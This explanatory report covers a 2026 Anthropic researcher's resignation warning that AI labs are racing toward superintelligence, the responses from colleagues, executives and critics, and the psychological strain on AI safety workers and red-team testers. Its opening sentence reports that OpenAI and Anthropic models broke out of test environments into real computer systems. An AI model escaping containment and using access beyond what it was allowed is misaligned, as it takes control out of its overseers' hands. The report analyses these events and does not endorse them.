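The alarm followed a summer of security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Much of the industry's worry was therefore public before Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned on 8 September.

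### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, 27, posted a seven-message thread on X shortly after 5 pm California time on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

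The third message, quoted in the blog post *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), was the most alarming. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard them "express fear privately".

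Coxon's claim was mainly about what AI developers believe. Several colleagues, who were in a good position to know, confirmed it, but their agreement shows only that the fear is common in the labs. They would need to give separate evidence that AI is likely to kill everyone.

In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises Coxon's complaint: the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it, and private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon did not say that the work was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". That is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he considered the race itself irresponsible,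 as he seems to have done.

In the same interview, described in Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This only partly supports his sincerity, because he still had equity in OpenAI.

### How colleagues and chief executives replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the thread began, according to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

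Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Marks, whom Nolan quotes, said he was speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had methods to nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align them. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, though he called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

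Hubinger's figure and Coxon's deadline refer to different periods. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, a little over 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. This is only an illustration, because Hubinger said "more than 10%" and the risk may well be uneven. But many readers will have combined the two statements into a claim stronger than either. Even *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post that is careful about most of the facts, puts Hubinger's estimate at over 10% "this decade" in its summary.

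In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Davila Montenegro objects to this kind of slippage, though he sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks. He notes that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that, by the same date, someone will deploy them, they will defeat every safeguard and they will then eliminate humanity. Each step needs its own argument. Coxon had written "could", but headlines easily drop that word. By 11 September the celebrity news site TMZ was promising to reveal when robots could wipe out the human race (*A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out*, 2026).

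The heads of the companies added their own warnings within days. Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes a series of statements in which the industry's most powerful executives called for a slowdown. It reports warnings from two chief executives, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

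Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon suggested in the thread that a remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He also told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would make things much more likely to go wrong.

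Coxon answered this argument in a question-and-answer session on X on 15 September. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in Business Insider, he said that nobody should take part in such a race even if it is inevitable. He also accused Anthropic of largely starting the latest stage of the race, in which companies are trying to build AI that improves itself. As evidence, he said that OpenAI had to drop its video generator Sora and other side projects to keep up.

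Amodei's case for staying in the race assumes that rivals would go about as fast without Anthropic. If Anthropic's presence makes them faster, the company has to improve safety enough to make up for the lost time. One abandoned product is weak evidence, since OpenAI could have had other reasons to drop it. Coxon also thought Anthropic's leaders were too suspicious of the Chinese and American governments to believe negotiations could succeed. If a negotiated slowdown is possible, a company that assumes otherwise may help prevent it.

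In Washington, members of both parties voiced concern. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, report that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks frightening and said guardrails were needed. Senator Bernie Sanders had already been working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned. A slowdown ran against the policy of the Trump administration, which the Associated Press noted was keen to win the race with Chinese companies.

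### Whether it was a publicity stunt

Sceptics noted the timing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Nolan, Anthropic reportedly hoped to list its shares by mid-October, and investors might value the company at close to $2 trillion. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, also noted the timing and complained that people were again being told the problem was especially urgent now. If a technology could end the world, investors may conclude that it could also transform the economy. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, add the critics' charge that the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

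Advertising is a weak explanation of Coxon's motives. An employee trying to promote his company would be unlikely to say that it was behaving irresponsibly, and a head of alignment science would be even less likely to say that there was no plan. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were scared. Curi and colleagues had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly spooked. Those conversations took place before the wave of publicity, although the reporters chose whom to speak to and did not name them.

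*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that extinction warnings can double as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power. A warning can do this even if it is sincere. But the companies did not seem to expect to benefit. VandeHei and Allen describe the labs as in "full panic" over public dislike of AI, and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop it before the election.

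Others suspected that campaigners had organised the affair. On conservative sites, Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, questioned the resignation, and Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, asked who was behind the panic. There is some evidence of planning. As paddo recounts, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. A journalist had evidently agreed to hold the story until a set time. People who want their departure noticed often make such arrangements, and doing so has no bearing on whether what Coxon said was true. It also wouldn't explain why researchers still at Anthropic supported him.

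Critics also questioned his experience. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), was surprised that Coxon had reached such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios it had been four months, which fits his account of leaving two months before he met Anthropic's six-month vesting requirement. Either way, he was new to Anthropic but not to the industry. He worked on training models, not on making them safe, so Hubinger is the more authoritative source on the state of alignment research.

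Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and suggests that Coxon's workplace had clouded his judgment. VandeHei and Allen describe working there more sympathetically. They write that Anthropic's employees watch AI improve all day, then spend their nights and weekends discussing with similar people how it could cure cancer or destroy humankind. People who see unreleased models weeks before anyone else are worth listening to, though with caution, because they hear mostly from one another.

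Benthall's objection is more specific. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, and argues that "AI" is far too vague to be the hazard. He also thinks mundane harms are much more likely. This is a fair criticism of the thread, which named hacking and acquiring "real power and resources" as future abilities but did not explain how they would lead to extinction. It is less persuasive as a reason to set the subject aside, because in his formula a very large exposure can outweigh a small probability.

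Some readers who accepted the warning found it unhelpful. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, which was what people should do. Coxon had urged lab researchers to call for different conditions, and a temporary ban is a proposal for governments, but neither gives ordinary readers much to act on. Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether he would have done more good by staying and raising his concerns internally.

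The warnings also made some people more suspicious of those who gave them. Zeteo, a left-wing outlet, took the danger seriously but mocked nearly every researcher it quoted. It suggested that producing a plan for alignment was Hubinger's own job, and questioned whether Thomas would really give up his equity once Anthropic's shares went on sale. VandeHei and Allen wrote that an ordinary American might ask why a company that calls its product dangerous is racing to build it.

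### Why one statement can release many

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how riots, strikes and similar events begin. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must act before he or she will. The model can also be applied to speaking out, as in a hypothetical lab with 100 employees who all privately fear that AI could kill everyone. One would say so in public even if nobody else had, so her threshold is 0. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. The first employee speaks, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

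Suppose a second lab is identical, except that the employee whose threshold was 1 now needs two people to have spoken. The first employee still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent because nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold is only slightly higher, at 49.51 instead of 49.5. An anonymous survey would find exactly the same fear in both labs, but an outsider would see an uproar in the first and a lone eccentric in the second.

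In an information cascade, people change what they say because they infer that others know something. In Granovetter's model, they need not learn anything about AI, because they already held their views and each new speaker makes it easier to voice them. If the September statements fit this model, they revealed existing fear in the labs and are not evidence that fear had grown. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, called the episode a "preference cascade", another name for the same idea.

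Several facts fit this explanation. Coxon reported private fear before anyone replied to him, and Wang and Marks then described such fear as widespread. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, waited until September to say that Coxon was right about what many researchers believed. The order of the replies also seems to fit. Hubinger was the first current employee to agree, so the others did not have to go first. Wolfe wrote more than three hours after Hubinger and was responding to Hubinger's post, not directly to Coxon's. Wang wrote about 16 hours after the thread began, and Thomas about 21.

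The concern that people hold back is also older than this episode. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explained that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that its one-sentence statement on extinction was meant to overcome this obstacle.

Other facts fit the model less well. In its simplest version, people who have spoken stay counted, so the 2023 statement and the earlier resignations should already have prompted anyone with a low threshold to speak. Much was also public by September. The July letter had over 1,100 signatures by one count and over 1,300 by another, including those of Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The same month, Hashim's *The AI slowdown is coming* quoted roon, a well-known industry account, as saying that, if a global slowdown could be coordinated, "i would likely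 press that magic button". Staff had mostly kept private the blunt version of the warning, which used the word "kill" and sometimes included a number.

The model can be adjusted to fit these events. Employees may count only recent statements, or only those from their own company, and the summer's incidents may have lowered everyone's threshold. Hubinger's seniority may also have made his reply count for more than an ordinary colleague's. These adjustments are all plausible, but with enough of them the model could fit almost any sequence of events.

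A simpler explanation could account for some of the later posts. By the time Thomas wrote, the thread was national news, and people often comment on what everyone is discussing, particularly when it concerns their employer. This doesn't explain Hubinger's reply, which came within an hour and a half. Also, everyone speaks in the imaginary lab, whereas Zeteo's list has nine names, including Coxon's, from companies with thousands of employees. An anonymous survey could help determine whether staff had been hiding their fear by asking them how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are. If they had been, staff surveyed before September would have underestimated their colleagues' worry, and staff surveyed afterwards would have estimated it more accurately.

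### Why earlier warnings spread less

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post about his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in two days.

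These messages differed more than paddo and Lichtenberg suggest. Leike was criticising his employer's priorities. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, but he meant a series of interconnected crises, and Gizmodo found the threat he described vague and mostly undefined. Coxon's warning was far easier to grasp. Plain language can't fully explain the public alarm, however, because Geoffrey Hinton had spoken plainly about catastrophe since leaving Google in 2023, and he was much better known.

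According to paddo, the replies made the difference. Earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies, while this time a senior colleague agreed and gave a number. The view counts lend this some support. Zeteo's article shows 40.2 million views for the reply from Hubinger, an Anthropic manager who agreed that AI could kill everyone, and 24.1 million for the Coxon post it was answering. But the reply may have been widely seen because the thread was already spreading fast.

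Lichtenberg emphasises the public's mood. When Hinton left Google, data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, were not a political issue. Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the companies may have been quicker to believe the worst of them. This explanation is reasonable, but a person can oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill and still think talk of extinction is silly. Nobody has shown that the people who shared the thread disliked data centres.

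Chance may also have mattered. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can determine whether a cascade begins. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more likely to be right than Hinton or Leike, and the silence that met Sharma is not evidence that he was wrong.

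### How large the wave was and how long it lasted

The best record of the wave is the view count of Coxon's first post, which several writers noted at different times:

| When | Time since posting | Views | Noted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 23 hours | Over 115 million | Mills |
| 10 September | 34 hours | 142 million | VandeHei and Allen |
| 10 September | 44 hours | Over 150 million | Forlini |
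| 13 September | Over 4 days | 169 million | paddo |

About two-thirds of the views recorded by 13 September came in the first day, at an average of about 5 million an hour. After the second day, the pace fell to well under half a million an hour. A copy of the post in Osterhout's essay of 15 September still shows 169 million views.

The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, which overstates what was measured. X counts how often it displays a post, so one person can account for several views, and many people will have scrolled past. Around 790,000 accounts liked the first post, or roughly one like for every 214 views.

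Interest in the subject outlasted interest in the post because the chief executives' statements gave journalists a second story. On 14 September, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that warnings from within the industry had revived the old debate over whether AI could escape human control. The next day, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, that public attention to AI risk had surged since the resignation and that the chief executives had fuelled it further. Most respondents to September's Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed news of the companies' calls for slower development, so the story had spread well beyond X.

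By the end of September, the story was shifting to governments. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led with a new dialogue between the United States and China on 29 September and an accord between six AI companies and the White House on 13 October. But its readers already follow the subject, so it is a poor guide to what everyone else was thinking about. A business magazine was still covering extinction warnings on 9 October, a month after the thread, in Serazio's article. None of these figures covers November or December 2026. Measuring how much attention remained by then would require comparing searches and news coverage in those months with the levels in August, before the alarm, and at the September peak.

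## What the work costs researchers psychologically

Days after resigning, Jacob Coxon told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Fear of this kind may make a researcher more careful, or it may disrupt her sleep for years. The surveys of AI researchers cover how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, but not what it is like to think about one every working day. *Knowing too much alone*, an EA Forum post about this distress, reports no known study of it among people in AI safety and governance and asks readers to point one out. The available evidence consists of small surveys, a few therapists' accounts, a newspaper report and some research on people who test AI models for harmful output.

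### What Greenberg's survey found

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, and his team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes, or on building the effective altruism community. He presented the results in June 2026 in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to take up such careers. The number of people who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez, the podcast's host, puts the total at about 80 in her episode summary. Respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45 and had typically spent less than ten years in their field.

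They ticked the psychological challenges they faced from a list:

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

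The median respondent ticked six problems. About half (52%) said these hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg reported that very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, though he gave no figure. He saw no contradiction, because those two diagnoses describe particular patterns and leave out much of what people find hard.

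The percentages are only approximate. If 80 people answered the question about burnout, the margin of error on 59% is about 11 points (1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 80)), so the true share could easily be anywhere from 48% to 70%. With 60 answers the range would be 47% to 71%, and with 110 it would be 50% to 68%. Imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety are within six points of one another, so their order in the table means little.

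That calculation assumes a random sample, but these people chose to take part. People who are struggling may be more willing to fill in a survey about psychological difficulties. If burned-out people were twice as likely to answer as others, a true rate of 42% would show up as 59%. But exhausted people also ignore surveys, and the worst affected may have already left the field. If burned-out people were half as likely to answer, the true rate would be about 74%. Both assumptions are plausible, and the range between the two estimates is wider than the margin of error.

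The list probably raised the numbers. While 22% ticked fear of death, only about 9% mentioned it when asked to describe their challenges in their own words. Loneliness and relationship difficulties came up in about 13% of the written answers, though 32% had ticked loneliness and 28% relationship difficulties. "Burnout" was also a loose category. Greenberg said the 59% had "some experience" of it and that people may mean anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function, so a bad month several years ago could count. A couple of respondents complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health gave them no way to say it had helped.

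None of these figures is specific to AI safety, since Greenberg gave no separate results for each cause. If half the respondents worked on AI, an overall burnout rate of 59% could mean 45% among them and 73% among the rest, or the reverse. Someone who watches slaughterhouse footage for an animal charity may also feel guilty on holiday for quite different reasons than someone who expects superintelligence by 2030. Even with a breakdown, a percentage based on 40 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The interview also took place before the September alarm, so the survey has no data on how that affected anyone.

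A smaller survey in Australia and New Zealand did focus on AI safety. Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 14 said they often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing a career in the field, and another 12 said they sometimes did. About 83% felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure at least sometimes. But more than half of the sample did not yet work in AI safety, and everyone in it lived far from the field's main hubs. Their loneliness may have had more to do with distance and job-hunting than with fear of an AI catastrophe.

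### How therapists describe the strain

Rodriguez also talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Their accounts, the survey's written answers and her own experience suggest a common course.

The work often feels good at first. A person becomes convinced that there is a huge danger few people have noticed and that she could help. Rodriguez remembered this as a "high" and said the ideas themselves were enjoyable, almost like good science fiction. Greenberg thought the reaction was common because special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive, gives life meaning and connects people to others who share it.

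The therapists said some people eventually enter a lasting, low-grade state of emergency. They are regularly aware that humanity is under threat and that nobody has it under control, so they feel unable to slow down. Greenberg explained that this vigilance prepares the body for drastic action, which is useful for escaping a fire but unhealthy when it lasts for months, and can upset digestion.

People in this state often check the news and X compulsively. Repeated exposure to something frightening usually makes it less so, but Greenberg explained why this may fail with the example of a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather forecast before every trip and cancels if it looks doubtful. He learns from each safe landing that flying is safe if he has checked the weather, so he needs to check again next time. A researcher who reads every post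 about a new model may similarly learn that she can cope only as long as she keeps reading.

Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is safe and existential risks are not, but she answered that following every development doesn't make anyone safer either. Greenberg added that perhaps 97% of the time, checking the news reminds people of a danger they already knew about. That number is a guess, and some AI researchers need to follow the field closely for their jobs. They may find it hard to tell diligence from compulsion.

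Guilt spoils the time researchers could use to recover. One respondent wrote that because the world's needs are practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Rodriguez had long believed that she wanted to work harder purely to do more good, but on reflection she noticed that she also wanted people to admire her and liked to think of herself as one of the few who could make a difference. Greenberg described how a community that values hard work can push its members to compete over how hard they work, past the point where anyone admires the result.

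Therapists reported that chronic stress turned into burnout, often in cycles, among people who had done the work for longer. One respondent described swinging between working frantically and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Others lost hope as they came to see that the problem was harder than they had thought.

The work also strains researchers' private lives. Friends and relatives may think the researchers have joined a cult. Within the community, a disagreement about whether to work at a frontier lab can end a friendship, because one friend may believe the other is helping to cause a catastrophe. Decisions about having children or saving for retirement become harder.

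This account is plausible, but it rests on the testimony of a few people. Therapists see people who seek help, so they are unlikely to meet researchers whose early excitement never wore off. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show that the stages follow one another. Rodriguez said that neither she nor Greenberg was an expert on mental health among people who work on existential risk. Greenberg was also promoting a self-help book that came out the same day as the episode, though 80,000 Hours has little to gain from making the careers it recommends sound miserable.

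Some respondents instead became less anxious when they began working on the problem, because doing something was easier to bear than dreading it. Greenberg compared this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients resume worthwhile activities before they feel like doing so. If he is right, many of the people who suffer most from fear of AI may have no part in the work. Researchers could test this by questioning people who are seeking their first job in the field, then questioning them again every few months, whether or not they get one.

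### Leave and counselling at the AI Security Institute

On 22 September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave because of psychological difficulties or had received professional counselling. Four people with knowledge of the matter blamed the intense testing before each new generation of models was released and the speed at which the technology was spreading and improving, according to a Korean account of the story, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026).

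Having four sources makes the report more credible than having one, and government staff have no financial interest in promoting a company's shares. But "several" could mean three people or fifteen, and the report combines leave with counselling, which is usually much less serious and may be a sign that an employer looks after its staff. Any organisation with more than 100 technical staff can expect some to be on leave or in counselling in an ordinary year. Showing that something unusual was happening would require the number of cases, the figure for earlier years and the rate in comparable teams, such as government cybersecurity staff, who also work to tight deadlines.

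The sources give two causes of distress that are hard to separate. When a company is about to release a much stronger model, testers have to work longer hours, and they also see what the model can do before almost anyone else. A tester who breaks down that week could be suffering from lack of sleep, fear or both. Some people at the AI Security Institute take the danger seriously. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, estimates the risk of extinction at about 50%.

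The Korean headline describes developers taking sick leave and quitting one after another, although the institute's staff are testers. The article also reports growing psychological strain among people who build AI at the frontier labs. This fits what Coxon and several Anthropic researchers had said that month about fear among their colleagues, but fear is not the same as illness. No frontier lab's sick leave rate is public, so nobody can say whether its staff are unwell more often than other engineers with demanding jobs.

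### People who test models for harmful output

Some of the best-documented psychological harm comes from red-teaming, in which companies preparing to release a model ask people to provoke it into producing dangerous or offensive material. A tester might pretend to be a white supremacist to see whether the model will write propaganda. She records what it produces and how harmful it is, then tries again. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that testers may first have to study hate groups to learn how their members talk. Testers succeed by finding worse and worse material, so the better they are at the job, the more of it they see.

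*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) brings together earlier studies of AI testing and similar occupations. Testers have reported persistent guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. They have also described moral injury, the guilt or shame people may feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest values. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done such testing, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that it "takes a deep emotional toll".

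Content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies, report many of the same symptoms. Pendse and colleagues argue that testing carries an additional risk because testers help create the material they see, whereas moderators look at what others have made. They point to studies of American veterans in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen.

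No one is hurt when a tester gets a chatbot to write something vile, but Pendse and colleagues defend the comparison with war by citing an experiment on simulated harm. Slater and others repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience in virtual reality, where participants gave what looked like electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she was not real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. Participants who communicated with her only through text, which is closer to what testers do, also showed more stress than at rest, although less than those who could see and hear her.

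The experiment makes it plausible that pretending to do harm is stressful. It can't show that the stress lasts, because participants took part only once, while a tester may do the job for months. However, when Anthropic measured its testers' wellbeing, it found that they felt positively about their tasks. The company had an interest in that result, but the difference could also come from the material people worked on, how long they worked on it or how easily they could stop.

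Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been doing this work for less than a year. One problem the study found was the marginalisation of vulnerable testers. It also cites earlier research which found that managers often failed to recognise the work of staff who check AI systems for bias and other harms, leaving those from minority groups feeling undervalued and sometimes burned out. Confidentiality can make this worse. Pendse and colleagues point out that companies often expect testers to keep quiet about what they find, so testers may be unable to explain a bad day to their families.

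These studies are about people who handle repulsive material, so their findings may not apply to others in AI safety, such as a mathematician who works on alignment and may never see a violent image. Testers who spend their days on hate speech may never think about superintelligence. People who test models for dangerous capabilities, as the AI Security Institute does, could be troubled by both the material they handle and the prospect of superintelligence.

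### Whether the stakes or the jobs are to blame

Members of the AI safety community disagree about why so many of them are struggling, and some blame the stakes. A psychotherapist who treats people in the field argues in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that their problems arise because the field is unusual. *Knowing too much alone* compares them with climate scientists, who may become more distressed as evidence of danger accumulates while few people around them know how to respond. The comparison draws on research showing that soldiers awaiting deployment can have signs of trauma over something that hasn't happened yet.

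Others think ordinary working conditions explain the distress. AI safety attracts ambitious young people, gives them short contracts, makes them compete repeatedly for new ones and rewards long hours. Early academic careers are similar, and academics have been unhappy for decades without fearing human extinction. They also warn that the stakes are a flattering explanation, because suffering from trying to save the world sounds nobler than suffering from job insecurity.

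Studies of PhD students and postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates, offer a rough comparison:

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics | Academic sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work–life balance | 68% had trouble switching off | 49% reported a long-hours culture at their university | 6,320 PhD students (*Nature*, 2019) |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 Australian PhD students |
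| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder | 7,600 postdocs (*Nature*) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% had symptoms of a depressive disorder | 7,600 postdocs (*Nature*) |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns | 7,600 postdocs (*Nature*) |

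Greenberg's figures are higher in every row except the last, but the academic studies mostly set a stricter standard. Anyone who worries about work could tick "anxiety" on Greenberg's list, whereas symptoms of an anxiety disorder are more serious. In the last row, the academic figure is higher even though Greenberg's question was broader, because it included cutting back. The Berlin study also took place during the Covid pandemic, when many people were lonely.

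A meta-analysis of nine studies, covering 15,626 PhD students, found clinically significant anxiety in 17% of them and depression in 24%. If very few of Greenberg's respondents had either disorder, they may have been in better mental health than the average PhD student, which would count against the theory that working on existential risk is unusually damaging. But the questionnaires may have differed, and the anxiety figure for postdocs is more than twice the one for PhD students, so two academic studies can differ by more than the gap between academics and Greenberg's respondents.

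Those who attribute the distress to the stakes reply that academia's misery has well-known causes, including low pay, too many PhDs and little job security. AI safety has far more money per person. If its researchers are similarly distressed without those pressures, they argue, something else must be contributing, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

That argument fails if AI safety has the same pressures, and the field seems to have several. Many newcomers start in fellowships that last three to five months or less. An analysis of 647 people who had completed one of nine such programmes found that 21.5% had done another. MATS, a well-known fellowship for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has recently accepted 4% to 7%. Of its past fellows, 63% applied for money to work independently straight after the programme. MATS also followed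 18 fellows for five months after their funding extensions ended, and found six working independently, four doing PhDs, three working at established organisations and three unemployed.

Postdocs usually have contracts of a year or more, so in this respect AI safety jobs may be less secure than academic ones. The comparison is weakest on pay, because some AI safety fellowships are generous. Nobody knows how many people in the field have stable jobs, since no published census separates permanent staff from fellows, grant recipients and people still looking for work. In the survey from Australia and New Zealand, the biggest obstacle was a lack of well-paid local jobs, followed closely by a lack of mentors. The survey didn't list fear of catastrophe as a possible obstacle, so it can't show whether that fear matters more than these practical problems.

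An older example also supports the mundane explanation. In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, IAPP's *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* reported exhaustion among staff whose job was to make companies' AI more ethical. Rumman Chowdhury, who led such a team at Twitter, said she had "burned out really hard at one point". Teams like hers mostly dealt with present harms, such as bias. People can evidently burn out on AI ethics without expecting AI to kill everyone, though they may still feel that a great deal depends on them.

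Working conditions probably explain much of the distress. The most common complaints in Greenberg's survey are ones that academics share, while hopelessness and fear of death, which seem most closely related to the stakes, are less common. This does not settle the dispute, because the stakes can also cause ordinary complaints. A researcher would give the same survey answer whether she cannot switch off because her manager sends messages at midnight or because she thinks an idle evening slightly raises the chance of extinction. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since people who think they are saving the world will accept hours and contracts they would refuse elsewhere.

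To separate the effects of insecure employment from those of the stakes, researchers would need to compare at least four groups: AI safety researchers in permanent jobs, AI safety researchers on short contracts, and machine-learning researchers with no special interest in catastrophe under each type of contract. Everyone would answer the same questionnaires and report their hours and their estimate of the risk. Suppose burnout was 30% among the ordinary researchers with permanent jobs and 50% among those on short contracts. If the figures for AI safety researchers were also 30% and 50%, contracts would be the likelier cause. If they were 45% and 65%, something about AI safety would be adding 15 points under either type of contract. Figures of 30% and 70% would suggest that the stakes mostly harm people whose jobs are already insecure.

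Anxious people may be more likely to go into AI safety, which would still bias such a comparison, so the study would need to measure anxiety before people joined the field. Researchers can't randomly assign a belief in human extinction, but a funder could randomly offer half of a group of equally qualified fellows two years of funding and the other half the usual six-month extension. If the fellows with longer contracts slept better and worried less while their estimates of the risk stayed the same, that would show that job insecurity causes at least some of the harm.

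### A guess at the lost output

People in the field have wondered how much psychological distress slows their work. The only figure in circulation is a rough estimate that a member of the AI safety community got from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It put the loss from psychological problems at about 6% to 7% of the field's total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 3% and 13%. The person who requested the estimate had only skimmed the model's reasoning, but found the conclusion fairly reasonable and suspected that the real loss was larger.

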